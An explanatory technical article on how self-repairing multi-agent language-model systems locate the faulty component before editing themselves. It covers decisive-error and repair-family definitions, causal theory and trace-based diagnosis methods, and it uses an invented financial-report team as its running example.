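# Locating the faulty component before a multi-component agent system repairs itself

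## Agent teams that edit themselves

A self-repairing agent system is software, built around one or more large language models, that changes its own instructions, tools or working procedure after it fails at a task. To choose a useful change, it has to find which part caused the failure. Software engineers call this fault localization and have studied it in ordinary programs for decades, but research on it in agent systems is recent. A programmer can ignore a bad hint from a debugging tool, but a system that edits itself may act on a wrong diagnosis before any person sees it.

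An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It receives a task, calls a search engine or runs some code, and uses the result to choose its next action. A multi-agent system divides the work among several agents with different roles. According to Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, the usual reason for this is that the skills a large task requires start to conflict when a single agent needs them all. Dividing the work also creates a problem, because a hallucinated fact or a wrong tool call can pass from one agent to the next and cause visible damage many steps later.

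### What the system can change

The harness is everything around the language model that shapes its behaviour: prompts, tools, the code that selects what the model sees, workflow rules and checks. A component is any part of the system that can change separately, such as one agent's prompt, a tool, a memory store or a workflow rule.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) writes the state of a self-editing agent after t rounds of change as θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ). M is the model's parameters. C is the text and data that condition the model, including prompts, stored memories and worked examples. T is the set of tools and skills. W is the architecture, which determines when each agent acts, how agents exchange messages, and what rules the system follows when it edits itself. Most work on self-repair leaves M unchanged, because rewriting a prompt costs far less than retraining a model.

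In *ReCreate* (2026), the editing agent controls five things: a prompt with the other agent's identity and core knowledge, a second prompt with its step-by-step procedure, a strategy for reading and writing memory, a folder of tools, and a folder of past lessons. *DAAF* (2026) divides the system more finely. It defines a component as a group of elements with a common functional role, and each editable item inside it has a stable identifier, a source location, a version and at least one validated replacement. This detail is useful because identifying "the retriever" as faulty leaves open whether to rewrite the retriever's prompt, its tool's description or the tool's code.

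### A team that reads company accounts

In an invented example, a team of four agents uses company accounts to answer questions. The planner splits a question into parts, the retriever fetches figures from published reports through a retrieval tool, the calculator does the arithmetic, and the reviewer checks the answer before it goes out. In one report, the revenue table lists 48,200 under the heading "in thousands", so revenue was $48.2 million. The retrieval tool copies the table's cells but drops the heading. The calculator therefore receives only 48,200, and the team answers that revenue was $48,200, which is too low by a factor of 1,000.

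Only some answers go wrong. A profit margin is unaffected because profit and revenue both lack the same factor, which cancels. Reports that print full dollar amounts don't trigger the error either. The failures therefore depend on both the question and the document, and a quick look at a few runs could easily miss the pattern.

Each run leaves a trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results, and each entry is a step. For the revenue question, the trace holds the planner's plan, the retriever's call to the tool, the tool's result, the calculator's figure and the reviewer's approval. The words "in thousands" appear in none of these steps because the tool removed them before its result was recorded.

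### The self-repair loop

A self-repair is a lasting edit that an agent system makes to its own components after a failure. The loop that produces one has four stages, here with the accounts team as the patient:

1. Notice a failure. A user complains about the revenue figure, or a test question with a known answer comes out wrong.
2. Locate its source. A diagnosing model, or some other procedure, examines the trace and the harness and picks out the retrieval tool.
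3. Write an edit. The editor, which is the agent or model that makes the change, rewrites the tool so that labels travel with the numbers.
4. Accept or reject the edit. The changed system runs on a set of tasks, and an acceptance gate keeps or discards the edit according to the results.

The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of taste. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls its stages Diagnose, Propose, Evaluate and Integrate. It includes noticing in diagnosis and splits the last stage in two.

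In *Sports Agent*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an Alibaba product that runs the whole loop. It answers questions about sports using databases, web search and reference material. The first version had a largely static configuration that engineers patched by hand, and its weekly factual accuracy fell from 88% to 75% in eight weeks. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in the agent's environment. After the playoffs, users asked less about results and more about trades. Over six months, the service gained three data sources, and more than 100 database fields changed.

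The later version checks its answers against the retrieved evidence, then assigns each failure either to the model that writes database queries or to the prompts and skills around it. It waits for related failures to accumulate before it proposes a limited edit to the harness. Each edit must then pass an independent audit, a replay of earlier runs and a regression test, which looks for tasks that worked before the edit and fail after it. Over 30 rounds of edits, the aggregate performance score rose by 10.8 points. The contribution of the locating stage can't be separated from that of the rest of the loop, because a strict gate can raise the score by itself if it rejects enough bad edits.

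Many self-editing systems have no locating stage at all. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* sorts its examples by mechanism, and keeps "diagnostic repair" apart from "search-based optimization", in which the system generates variants and retains those that score well. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a clear case of the latter. Their agent can edit its entire codebase, including its own prompts and tools. In each round the best version so far looks through an archive of earlier versions and their results, picks an improvement and implements it. "Best" means the highest utility:

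U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

Score is the benchmark result on a scale from 0 to 1, cost and time are measured per problem, and a timeout halves U. No term refers to a component or to the cause of a failure. The agent notices a problem only by reading a low number, and then writes an edit.

Over 15 rounds of editing itself, the agent raised its success rate from 17% to a peak of 53% on 50 software-repair problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The improvement was not steady, and three successive versions scored 44%, 27% and 53%. The run cost about $7,000 because every new version had to go through the benchmarks to show whether it was better. A good diagnosis could save some of that money by ruling out most edits before they are tested.

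In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a population of coding agents that rewrite their own code, a model reads the log of a failed task before it proposes a change. But Rong He (2026) points out in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* that higher scores among the surviving versions don't show whether the failure guided the edit. The model may have produced many variants, some of them useful for unrelated reasons, and the selection step may have kept those.

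### Older versions of the problem

The practice of locating a fault before fixing it comes from software debugging. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016) uses three terms from an engineering standard to separate causes from symptoms. A fault is an incorrect step, process or data definition in the program. An error is a difference between a computed value and the correct one, and a failure is the system's inability to meet its requirements. In the accounts team, the instruction that discards the label is the fault, the unlabelled 48,200 is the error and the answer sent to the user is the failure. Many automated methods compare the parts of a program that run in passing tests with those that run in failing ones, and rank the parts by how likely they are to contain the fault. Developers rarely use these methods and still rely mostly on print statements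 and breakpoints, which are among the oldest debugging tools.

Engineers who diagnose physical devices met a more abstract form of the problem. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts from a logical description of how each component behaves when it works. If an observation contradicts the description, some component must be abnormal, and a diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose abnormality would remove the contradiction. Reiter's example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1, but it outputs the reverse. A fault in one particular gate could explain this, as could faults in either of two pairs of gates. An engineer has to take further measurements inside the circuit to determine which explanation is correct.

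*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that captions images in three stages: a detector lists the objects it finds, a language model writes candidate captions, and a reranker picks one. Blame is hard to assign because all three components can be partly right at once. The researchers paid crowdworkers to correct the output of one component at a time, then ran the rest of the pipeline on the corrected version. Fixing the detector improved the results by 18%, fixing the language model by 3%, and fixing the reranker by 27%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

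Some corrections made captions worse. For one image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When the list was corrected, the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and wrote about a person instead. Later components can come to depend on the mistakes of earlier ones, so correcting one component may make the whole system worse.

### Why agent teams are harder to diagnose

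Agent teams are as entangled as those pipelines, and their results also vary by chance. The same unchanged system can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next, because language models usually sample their output at random and tools or websites respond differently from run to run. A success after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit helped. To find tasks that an agent reliably failed, *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept only those the agent had failed in three independent attempts.

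The components also communicate in ordinary language. A conventional program can reject a value of the wrong type, and each of Reiter's gates has a truth table, but nobody can write a comparable description of a correct message from a planner. "Revenue was 48,200" is a well-formed sentence, so the calculator has no formal basis for rejecting it. An error can therefore pass between several agents undetected, and it looks better established each time an agent repeats it in fluent prose.

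Once the bad decision has been found, the team still has to work out what to edit. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents the repair system HarnessFix, explains that prompts, retrieved context, tools and workflow jointly shape an agent's behaviour at run time, so a failure seldom corresponds to one place in the code. The accounts team is a comparatively easy case because its tool does contain a faulty instruction. The calculator's decision to treat a bare number as dollars is harder to trace. It might come from a vague prompt, a missing rule about units, the wording of the retriever's message or a habit of the underlying model. Several of these may contribute, in which case changing only one might not fix the failure.

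### Correcting a run and changing the system

Repair can mean either a run correction or a lasting edit. Suppose the reviewer flags $48,200 as implausible for a large company and sends the question back. The retriever opens the original report, finds the label, and the team gives the right answer. This run correction leaves the retrieval tool unchanged, so the tool will still drop labels on the next question about revenue. A lasting edit changes the tool and therefore affects every later run.

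*PFAgent* (2026), an assistant for analysing electricity grids, has two repair mechanisms. One is a loop that fixes problems within a single session. The other collects verified failures from tests and user feedback and updates the agent's prompt rules for all future sessions. Without these updates, the same class of error would return in each new session.

This difference changes what counts as a good diagnosis. Telling the calculator to multiply by 1,000 would fix the one failed run, but as a standing rule it would make every answer drawn from a report in full dollars wrong. Much of the research on locating faults is limited to identifying which agent or step went wrong in a single finished trace. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) notes that even methods that intervene in runs are scored on fixed traces, outside any loop that keeps editing itself. In their survey,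 Qi and colleagues likewise find that researchers mostly grade whether a method names the right agent or step, and seldom check whether the answer supports a repair.

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues show why the gap matters. Agents learned only from failed runs, using methods that write lessons into memory, reusable skills or the harness. The edits helped agents solve some of the tasks they had previously failed. On unseen tasks the gains were small, and some systems got worse, even when the stream of failures grew to 800 tasks. In samples the researchers read by hand, between 25% and 53% of the edits rested on a misidentified or invented cause, depending on the model, method and environment. Other edits turned a sensible observation into an overly broad rule. For example, advice to go back before starting a new search became a rule to always go back from a results page. The agents received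 no feedback on their results, which is a harsher condition than many deployed systems face, and they diagnosed failures better when given feedback.

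## What "the faulty component" means

The accounts team's error clearly starts with a tool that drops the words "in thousands", but correcting any of three steps in the five-step trace would have prevented the wrong answer. The tool could have returned the label (step 3), the calculator could have requested the missing unit (step 4), or the reviewer could have rejected revenue of $48,200 as too low for a large company (step 5). The planner's plan (step 1) and the retriever's call (step 2) were sound. Researchers have defined the step to blame in several ways, and these definitions identify different steps in this trace.

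### The decisive error

Much of the research uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who built the Who&When collection of failed runs. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace it with a correct action, keep the earlier steps as they were and let the later ones change in response. Call the new run τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The mistake is a decisive error if

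Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several mistakes pass this test, the researchers take the earliest. In the accounts run, steps 3, 4 and 5 all pass, so the decisive error is the tool's result at step 3. That is useful to anyone who wants to edit the system, but the definition pairs each step with an agent, and the tool isn't an agent. A strict labeller would have to name the retriever, even though nothing is wrong with its prompt.

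Choosing the earliest error is a convention, since the tool's omission and the reviewer's approval both pass the same test. In the original wording, later steps are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which can be read in two ways. Suppose a user asks for the combined revenue of two companies, and the tool returns 48,200 and 31,500, both without their "in thousands" labels. Correcting only the first result gives a total of $48,231,500, when the right answer is $79.7 million. If the later agents act as they normally would, neither tool result is decisive, and the earliest decisive error is the calculator's failure to ask about units. If every later mistake is also corrected, the first tool result becomes decisive, but this means correcting two faults and attributing the failure to only one.

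Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, extend the definition to runs that no single correction can fix, where the decisive error is the step whose correction reduces the failure the most. This works if failure is measured by degree. With a pass-or-fail verdict, the run still fails after correcting either of the two tool results, so the two tie, with neither correction reducing the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the original definition, with one agent and one step.

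*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a failure has a single true faulty step, because whether an action is a mistake depends on what the observer thinks the agents should have done. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so the two blame different steps. Three experts marked the failure-inducing steps in 289 failed runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. These figures probably overstate the disagreement about decisive errors. The experts worked from the written trace and could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disputed steps may be minor slips that a rerun would show to be harmless.

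### The last chance to recover

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the failure step for their benchmark TraceElephant as the earliest point after which failure is inevitable:

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation of steps 1 to t ends in failure }

The faulty component is the one that acts at t*. It can be an agent or a functional part of a single agent, such as its planning module. If an early mistake is still recoverable because a later verifier is meant to catch it, the verifier becomes the faulty component when it misses the mistake. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) similarly defines the decisive action as the one that puts the system into a state that inevitably leads to failure.

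In the accounts run, the reviewer's job is to check answers, so t* is step 5 and the blame moves from the tool to the reviewer. If the team had no reviewer and the calculator were not required to check its inputs, the blame would return to the tool, even though the tool was unchanged.

Inevitability is also hard to establish for language models. Because they sample their output, they could recover by luck almost until the answer is delivered, so applying the formula literally would place most failure steps near the end of the run. Chen and colleagues avoid this by taking each component's role into account, but the result then depends partly on a judgement about what each component should have done. This suits an investigation of why a safeguard failed, but is less useful for choosing a lasting repair. A stricter reviewer might catch the error in revenue of $48,200 and still approve legal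 costs of $9,400 that were really $9.4 million.

### Joint faults and alternative repairs

Both definitions return one step. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, define a set of answers instead, the minimal repair family. Let C be the steps that an investigator is able to correct. For any subset S of C, correct all the steps in S, rerun what follows r times, and let p̂(S) be the share of reruns that succeed. Set h(S) = 1 if p̂(S) reaches a chosen threshold θ, and h(S) = 0 otherwise. The unmodified run must fail, so h(∅) = 0. If q is the largest number of steps to correct together, the family is

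F = { S ⊆ C : 1 ≤ |S| ≤ q, h(S) = 1, and h(T) = 0 for every T ⊊ S }.

A set belongs to the family if correcting all of it restores success and correcting only part of it does not.

For the question about one company, with steps 3, 4 and 5 open to correction, F = {{3}, {4}, {5}}. These are alternative repairs, since correcting any one of the steps is enough. For the question about two companies, let u and v be the two tool results and allow corrections only to them. Both need fixing, so F = {{u, v}}, a joint fault. If correcting either one had been enough, F would have been {{u}, {v}}. A plain list of suspects would be "u, v" in both cases. The difference matters because an editor can choose between alternative repairs, but when the fault is joint, it might correct u alone, see no improvement and wrongly rule u out.

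A joint fault in two steps can come from one component. The same tool produced u and v, so one lasting edit to the tool repairs both.

Theories of causation have a similar distinction. The usual starting point is the "but-for" test from law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The definition of the decisive error applies this test to steps. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) describes two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. In one scenario, either match alone would burn the whole forest, while in the other, the fire needs both. Under the paper's definition, each match is a cause in both scenarios, so one can't tell from the list of causes which scenario occurred.

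Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, separates them. Under the modified definition, a set of events X is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- X and the outcome both happened.
- Changing X would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other facts held fixed as they actually were.
- No smaller part of X meets these conditions.

If either fire-starter alone would have been enough to start the fire, the two together form one cause. Similarly, faults that can each ruin the run alone need to be repaired together. If the fire needed both fire-starters, each is a cause by itself, just as repairing any one fault is enough when the faults do harm only in combination.

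Repairing the component that caused a failure may still not fix the failure. In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Her throw is the cause, since Billy's rock never hit the bottle, but saving the bottle would have required stopping both throws. Similarly, suppose the calculator's input routine strips out any text that comes with a number. In the failed run it had nothing to strip, because the tool had already dropped the label. The tool caused the failure, but repairing it alone would leave the answer wrong, because the input routine would then strip the label.

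Reiter's minimal diagnoses are rival hypotheses about which components are faulty, although they look much like a repair family. Reiter derives them from conflict sets, which are groups of components that cannot all be working given what the engineer observed. In the faulty adder, the two exclusive-or gates form one conflict set, because the sum digit would have been different if both worked. The first exclusive-or gate, the second "and" gate and the "or" gate form another, because the carry would have been different if all three worked. A diagnosis is a minimal set of gates that includes at least one from each conflict set. The first exclusive-or gate is a diagnosis by itself, and so is the second exclusive-or gate paired with either the second "and" gate or the "or" gate.

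These diagnoses compete because they make different claims about which gates are broken, but several alternative repairs can all be valid. Correcting any one of steps 3, 4 and 5 would have rescued the accounts run, and further measurement can't change that. Choosing among them requires another criterion, such as which edit would help the most future questions.

### Searching for the whole family

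Finding a repair family by brute force takes a lot of computation. With 14 candidate steps, there are 106 sets to try, counting the empty set, single steps and pairs, and each may need several reruns. Li and colleagues reduce the number with a method called Graph-Constrained Joint Replay. Replay means restoring a run to a chosen step and continuing from there, in this case with a corrected message.

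The method represents the run as a graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps that depend on it. It works in three stages:

1. Discard every step that has no path to the failure.
2. List each remaining step as a candidate. Add a pair only if its two steps come from different agents, neither influences the other, and both feed into a later step that combines several inputs.
3. Replay the single corrections, then the pairs. Skip any pair that contains a successful single correction, since it can't be minimal.

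The main test used 120 simulated workflows in which agent A passes work to B and C, and both report to D. The agents performed integer operations and used no language models. There were 30 cases each of single faults, joint faults, alternative repairs and sequential joint faults, in which one faulty step feeds the other. Sequential faults are outside the method's scope, and it returned no answer for any of them. On the other 90 cases, it recovered the same families as exhaustive search, using an average of 25.3 replays where exhaustive search used 56.3.

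Replaying one correction at a time solved the single-fault and alternative-repair cases but none of the 30 joint faults. In a smaller trial with a real language model, the researchers corrupted numbers in messages between four agents. The full method again recovered every family in all 24 cases. A model that only read the log identified a third of the families overall and none of the joint faults.

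The perfect scores depend a good deal on the set-up. The method is guaranteed to find every family in its candidate list if the replay outcomes are fixed, and the in-scope cases were the kinds it was built to handle. It also had the complete graph. When the researchers hid a random 10% of the arrows, the share of exact matches fell from 1.000 to 0.552. At least one true repair set was still fully visible in 73.3% of cases, but the missing arrows could hide other true repair sets or disqualify a valid pair. A real team's graph would probably have such gaps, because message order shows who spoke after whom but not always which earlier message an agent relied on.

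The restrictions on pairs exclude both joint faults in the accounts example. In the first, one retriever fetched both unlabelled figures, and in the second, the tool that drops labels feeds the calculator routine that strips them. Sequential faults like the second seem likely in any team that passes work from one member to the next.

The researchers also gave the method the clean replacement messages, which they had because they planted the errors themselves. The method does not write repairs, so anyone using it on the accounts team would already need to know that the figure should have read "48,200 thousand".

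### Components that depend on each other's mistakes

Nushi and colleagues had described the underlying difficulty in 2016, in their study of the image-captioning system with a detector, a language model and a reranker. Their measure gives "faulty component" a further meaning, the part whose correction would improve the results most. Judges found 57.8% of the original captions satisfactory on a set of 1,000 images. The simulated fixes changed that share as follows:

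| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The reranker acts last, so a person who picks the best of its top ten captions can avoid many errors made by earlier components. The large gain from this fix therefore doesn't show that the reranker made the worst mistakes. The fix is also limited, since only 80.8% of the images had a satisfactory caption among the ten.

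One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57. The language model built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. Each component was partly wrong, and the researchers could not separate how much each contributed to the error. They call this entanglement. They test for it by fixing the components separately and then together, because entangled components may show little improvement until they are fixed together.

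The teddy bear in glasses is an example of non-monotonic error, in which a better component makes the whole system worse. The effect also appears in the averages. When workers corrected only the objects in the detector's list, 69.1% of captions were satisfactory. When they corrected the activities as well, the share fell to 68.0%. When they corrected only the activities, it was 57.1%, slightly below that of the untouched system. The language model sometimes used the right verb in phrases that made no sense, such as "a woman holding an office".

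Non-monotonic error weakens every definition that relies on correcting a step and checking the outcome. A step can be wrong and still not count as faulty under such a definition, because a later component mishandles the corrected version. Suppose someone had patched the calculator to multiply every figure from this source by 1,000, labelled or not. The team would answer correctly. If an editor then repaired the tool so that the label arrived, the calculator would convert the figure twice and report revenue of $48.2 billion. Repairing only the defective tool would therefore break a working system.

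### Faults between agents

In some failures every agent follows its instructions. Suppose the retriever is prompted to report figures as printed, and the calculator is prompted to treat all figures as dollars. Neither instruction is unreasonable, but the team has no rule about who converts the units. Correcting either agent's message would make the run succeed, so the repair family would contain those two corrections as alternatives, but not the missing rule, because the rule was never a step in the trace.

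This limit is explicit in Halpern and Pearl's account, where a cause is always relative to a model. Anything the model omits or treats as fixed background cannot be a cause within it. For example, if a model of a fire has no variable for oxygen, oxygen can't be a cause of the fire in that model. A search that considers only agents and steps will therefore attribute an interface fault to one of the agents.

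*AgentAsk* (2025) looks for faults at the handoffs between agents. In its 824 annotated cases, 36.8% of the errors were corrupted signals, 29.1% were missing data, 27.3% were references whose meaning had drifted, and 6.8% were mismatches between a task and the receiving agent's abilities. These percentages cover only errors annotated at handoffs, so they don't measure how often a failure lies within an agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) also includes failures that belong to no single agent. For example, two parties may keep records that disagree where the procedure requires them to match. The paper suggests fixing the protocol between the parties.

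*DeepInsight II* (2026), a paper on robots, describes two kinds of fault at a handoff between stages. In one, the test for finishing a stage and the test for starting the next measure different things, and adding the missing convention solves the problem. In the other, the tests agree, but the range of acceptable starting positions is about as narrow as the robot's smallest movement. The robot can't reliably land inside that range, so engineers have to change its available actions rather than add a convention.

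### Faults in the task or the grader

The definitions above also assume that the verdict of failure is correct. Suppose someone wrote the accounts team's test by copying the same table cell, so the answer key reads $48,200. A team with a repaired tool answers $48.2 million and fails. A search for the decisive error would then identify the tool result that now correctly includes the label, because changing it would turn the failure into a pass.

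For this reason, some researchers check the verdict before they diagnose the agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) does this for 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. It first sorts each run into one of four groups: a genuine agent failure, a correct result that the evaluator rejected, a broken task, or a case with too little evidence to decide. It then diagnoses what the agent did wrong only in the genuine agent failures. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) divides benchmark defects further, with separate categories for wrong reference solutions, faulty instructions and problems in the environment where the agent runs.

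*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) treats a coding task as faulty if a competent developer who read only the prompt could not reliably produce a passing solution, even if the agent's solution was also wrong for other reasons. Running out of time because of an inefficient strategy counts as the agent's error. People can apply this distinction fairly consistently. For *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), annotators sorted a sample of 50 errors from a data-engineering benchmark into agent-caused and benchmark-caused, with an agreement score of 0.851, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Errors were harder to classify when a specification might have been unclear or might simply have allowed several valid formats.

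Comparing different agents can also expose a bad grader. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) recommends that when every agent fails a task in the same way, developers suspect a defect in the specification or the evaluator and check for one. In its most serious case, the agents were right and the evaluator's engineering was wrong. The benchmark's built-in checks could not have caught the error, because the reference answers came from the same evaluator code. This comparison is harder for a team that edits itself, because its successive versions usually share the same underlying model. When they all fail a task in the same way, the cause could be either a bad grader or a shared weakness.

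## Locating faults from execution records

Once a team has ruled out a faulty grader, it can start searching with the records it already has. It can have a language model read the trace of the failed run, use a formula to compare failed runs with successful ones, or use a specialised model trained on traces with known faults. All three methods depend on what the traces contain. In the accounts run, the words "in thousands" never entered the trace, so the missing label has to be inferred from a number that looks too small.

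### Reading a single trace

In the paper that introduced Who&When, Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of showing a failed run to a language model. The model always received the user's question and, in some tests, the correct answer.

The simplest procedure is to give a model the whole trace in one prompt and have it name the responsible agent, the step at which that agent first went wrong, and the reason. The prompt requires the model to choose an agent even if none made an obvious mistake.

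Another procedure goes through the trace one step at a time. At each step, the model receives everything up to that point and outputs "yes" if the latest action contains an error that could hinder the work. The search stops at the first "yes". If there is none, the search ends without a diagnosis.

The last procedure repeatedly halves the trace. The model picks the half that contains the critical mistake, then is given only that half and picks again, until one step remains.

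A model that reads the whole log at once tends to place the fault where trouble becomes visible. One Who&When question is about the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper on feeding a dragon. Early in the run, the web agent retrieved poor results that the rest of the work depended on. According to *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, a model that read the log selected a later file-reading step as the fault, and that step's output contained the words "Error" and "file not found". In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, a model given the whole trace for the same question picked step 22, a warning from the coordinating agent, whereas the human label was step 4.

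Reading one step at a time has a different weakness, because the model can't see what happened next. In the accounts run, a bare 48,200 from a tool looks like an ordinary result, so the model would probably pass over step 3 and stop at the calculator. It can also stop too early, at an error that the agents later corrected. Human labels may contain the same mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compared its diagnoses of natural failures with existing labels. Where it placed the fault at a later step than the label, the labelled step was usually a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different fault caused the failure.

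With halving, a wrong choice is permanent. The first split of the accounts trace puts steps 1 to 3 in one half and steps 4 and 5 in the other. If the model picks the second half because the calculator's assumption looks suspicious, it can no longer see or choose the tool's result. A 64-step trace needs six choices. If each choice independently had a 90% chance of being right, the model would reach the correct step only 53% of the time.

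The procedures also differ in cost. Suppose a trace has n steps of about T tokens each, where tokens are the word fragments that language models process. Leaving out the instructions, the costs are:

- all at once: nT
- repeated halving: nT × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which is less than 2nT
- one step at a time, stopping at step k: T × k(k + 1)/2

At 50 steps, going through the whole trace one step at a time costs about 25 times as much as reading it once.

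### Narrowing the search first

Zhang and colleagues also combined two of their procedures. A model first reads the whole trace and names an agent, then goes through that agent's steps one by one. This prevents an early false alarm about another agent from ending the search. But if the model names the wrong agent, it can't find the faulty step.

Sun and colleagues instead shortlist suspicious steps. In one version, a model reads the trace step by step and continues past the first step it flags, stopping when it has flagged five steps in a long trace or three in a short one, or when it reaches the end. A model then receives the full trace, with a note that the flagged steps deserve special attention, and chooses one.

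The other version builds the shortlist from two rules about common failures. The "overstep" rule flags an agent that exceeds its authority, for instance when an agent meant to carry out commands ends the whole run. The "loop" rule flags a command that the coordinating agent has repeated, along with the replies to it. On the fish-bag question, the loop rule helped produce a shortlist of steps 3, 4, 6, 8 and 50. Steps 3 and 6 were near-identical instructions, steps 4 and 8 were the web agent's replies, and the model correctly chose step 4.

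The table gives the average cost of each procedure on the long traces in Who&When, which come from a hand-built agent system.

| Procedure | Prompts for n steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 17,106 |
| Repeated halving | about log₂ n | 34,659 |
| One step at a time | up to n | 87,720 |
| Agent first, then step | 1, plus up to one for each of that agent's steps | 149,177 |
| Stepwise shortlist, then choice | up to n + 1 | 111,310 |
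| Rule-based shortlist, then choice | a few | 24,657 |

Reading one step at a time cost only about five times as much as reading the whole record at once, because the model usually stopped well before the end.

The rules take little compute, but they only cover the failures their designers anticipated. In the accounts run, no agent repeated a command or exceeded its authority, so the rules would produce an empty shortlist. The stepwise version isn't limited to anticipated failures, but on a long trace it could fill its shortlist with early slips before reaching the real fault. Sun and colleagues found that on short traces a random shortlist worked almost as well as a reasoned one. Three random steps out of about nine would include the right one only about a third of the time, so much of the shortlist's benefit on those traces may have come from something else, such as the wording of the final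 prompt.

### Building a dependency graph

A trace lists steps in time order, but a step may depend on something much earlier. Several methods therefore build a graph of these dependencies before choosing a likely cause, and Qi and colleagues describe three of them. GraphTracer follows the flow of information between agents. CHIEF arranges the run into a hierarchy and works backwards from the failure to separate causes from symptoms. AgentTrace links steps by order, messages and shared data, then traces back from the visible error and ranks the candidates by their position and connections.

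Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anomalies to Failures*, present CEG-Agent, in which a language model builds the graph with a set of specialised tools. It separates three things that other methods often lump together. An anomaly is an irregularity that did no harm, such as a wordy message. An error is a deviation that helped to cause the failure, and a failure is the bad outcome itself. The model can return to earlier work, but the main stages are:

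1. Divide the trace into events, each with a thought, an action and an observation.
2. Identify the failure, or at most three failures.
3. Propose a small set of errors. Attach each one to an event and mark it as a root cause, a propagated error or an amplification of another error.
4. Draw arrows to show which errors caused or amplified others, and which contributed to the failure.
5. List the anomalies separately, so that they receive no blame.
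6. Check the graph and correct it.
7. Rate how much it would help to fix each error by itself: high, medium or low.

For the accounts run, the graph might start with the unlabelled tool result as the root cause. Arrows would lead from it to the calculator's assumption and to the reviewer's approval. All three errors should receive a high rating, since correcting any one of them would have made the run succeed.

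The checks in stage 6 mainly cover form. Every error must belong to an event and have a path to the failure, and every arrow must connect permitted types. A model that wrongly identifies the planner as the faulty component can satisfy these rules by drawing an arrow from the plan to the wrong answer. Another language model reviews the content, but it uses the same trace.

The ratings in stage 7 are also estimates, because the method doesn't rerun the task. Each rating covers only one error, which is a problem for joint faults such as the two unlabelled figures in the combined-revenue question. Even accurate ratings could be low for both errors, and a developer might ignore them. Qi and colleagues point to DoVer as a system that tests a diagnosis from the log with an intervention.

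### Counting across many runs

Statistical methods don't need to understand any single trace. They compare failing runs with passing ones, as in conventional software debugging. Engineers have several formulas for this, and a common one is the Ochiai score:

Ochiai = n_cf / √[(n_cf + n_uf) × (n_cf + n_cs)]

Here n_cf is the number of failing runs that use the part, n_uf is the number of failing runs that don't, and n_cs is the number of passing runs that use it. The score is n_cf divided by the square root of the product of the number of failing runs and the number of runs that use the part.

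Suppose the accounts team answers ten questions and gets six wrong. It looks up a table in all six failing runs and in one of the four passing runs, where the report happened to print full dollar amounts. The planner is active in all ten runs.

- Table lookup: 6 / √(6 × 7) = 0.93
- Planner: 6 / √(6 × 10) = 0.77

The lookup ranks first, which is useful because the faulty tool performs it. The ranking of the agents is less useful. If F of N runs fail, any part that is active in every run scores F / √(F × N) = √(F/N), which depends only on the failure rate. The planner, retriever, calculator and reviewer all take part in every run, so each scores √0.6, or 0.77. A method has to count their individual actions to separate them.

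A symptom can also score high. If the reviewer adds the note "this figure looks low" in all six failing runs and none of the passing ones, the note scores a perfect 1.00 and ranks above the lookup that caused the problem.

FAMAS, the method in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, adapts this approach to agent teams. It reruns the failed task 20 times, and a language model turns each log into a list of triples (agent, action, resulting state). The model then groups triples that mean the same thing, so that one action worded two ways isn't counted as two. FAMAS scores every triple and selects the highest-ranked one as the cause of the failure.

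Its formula starts from another standard score, Kulczynski2, which averages the share of failing runs that use the action and the share of action-using runs that fail.

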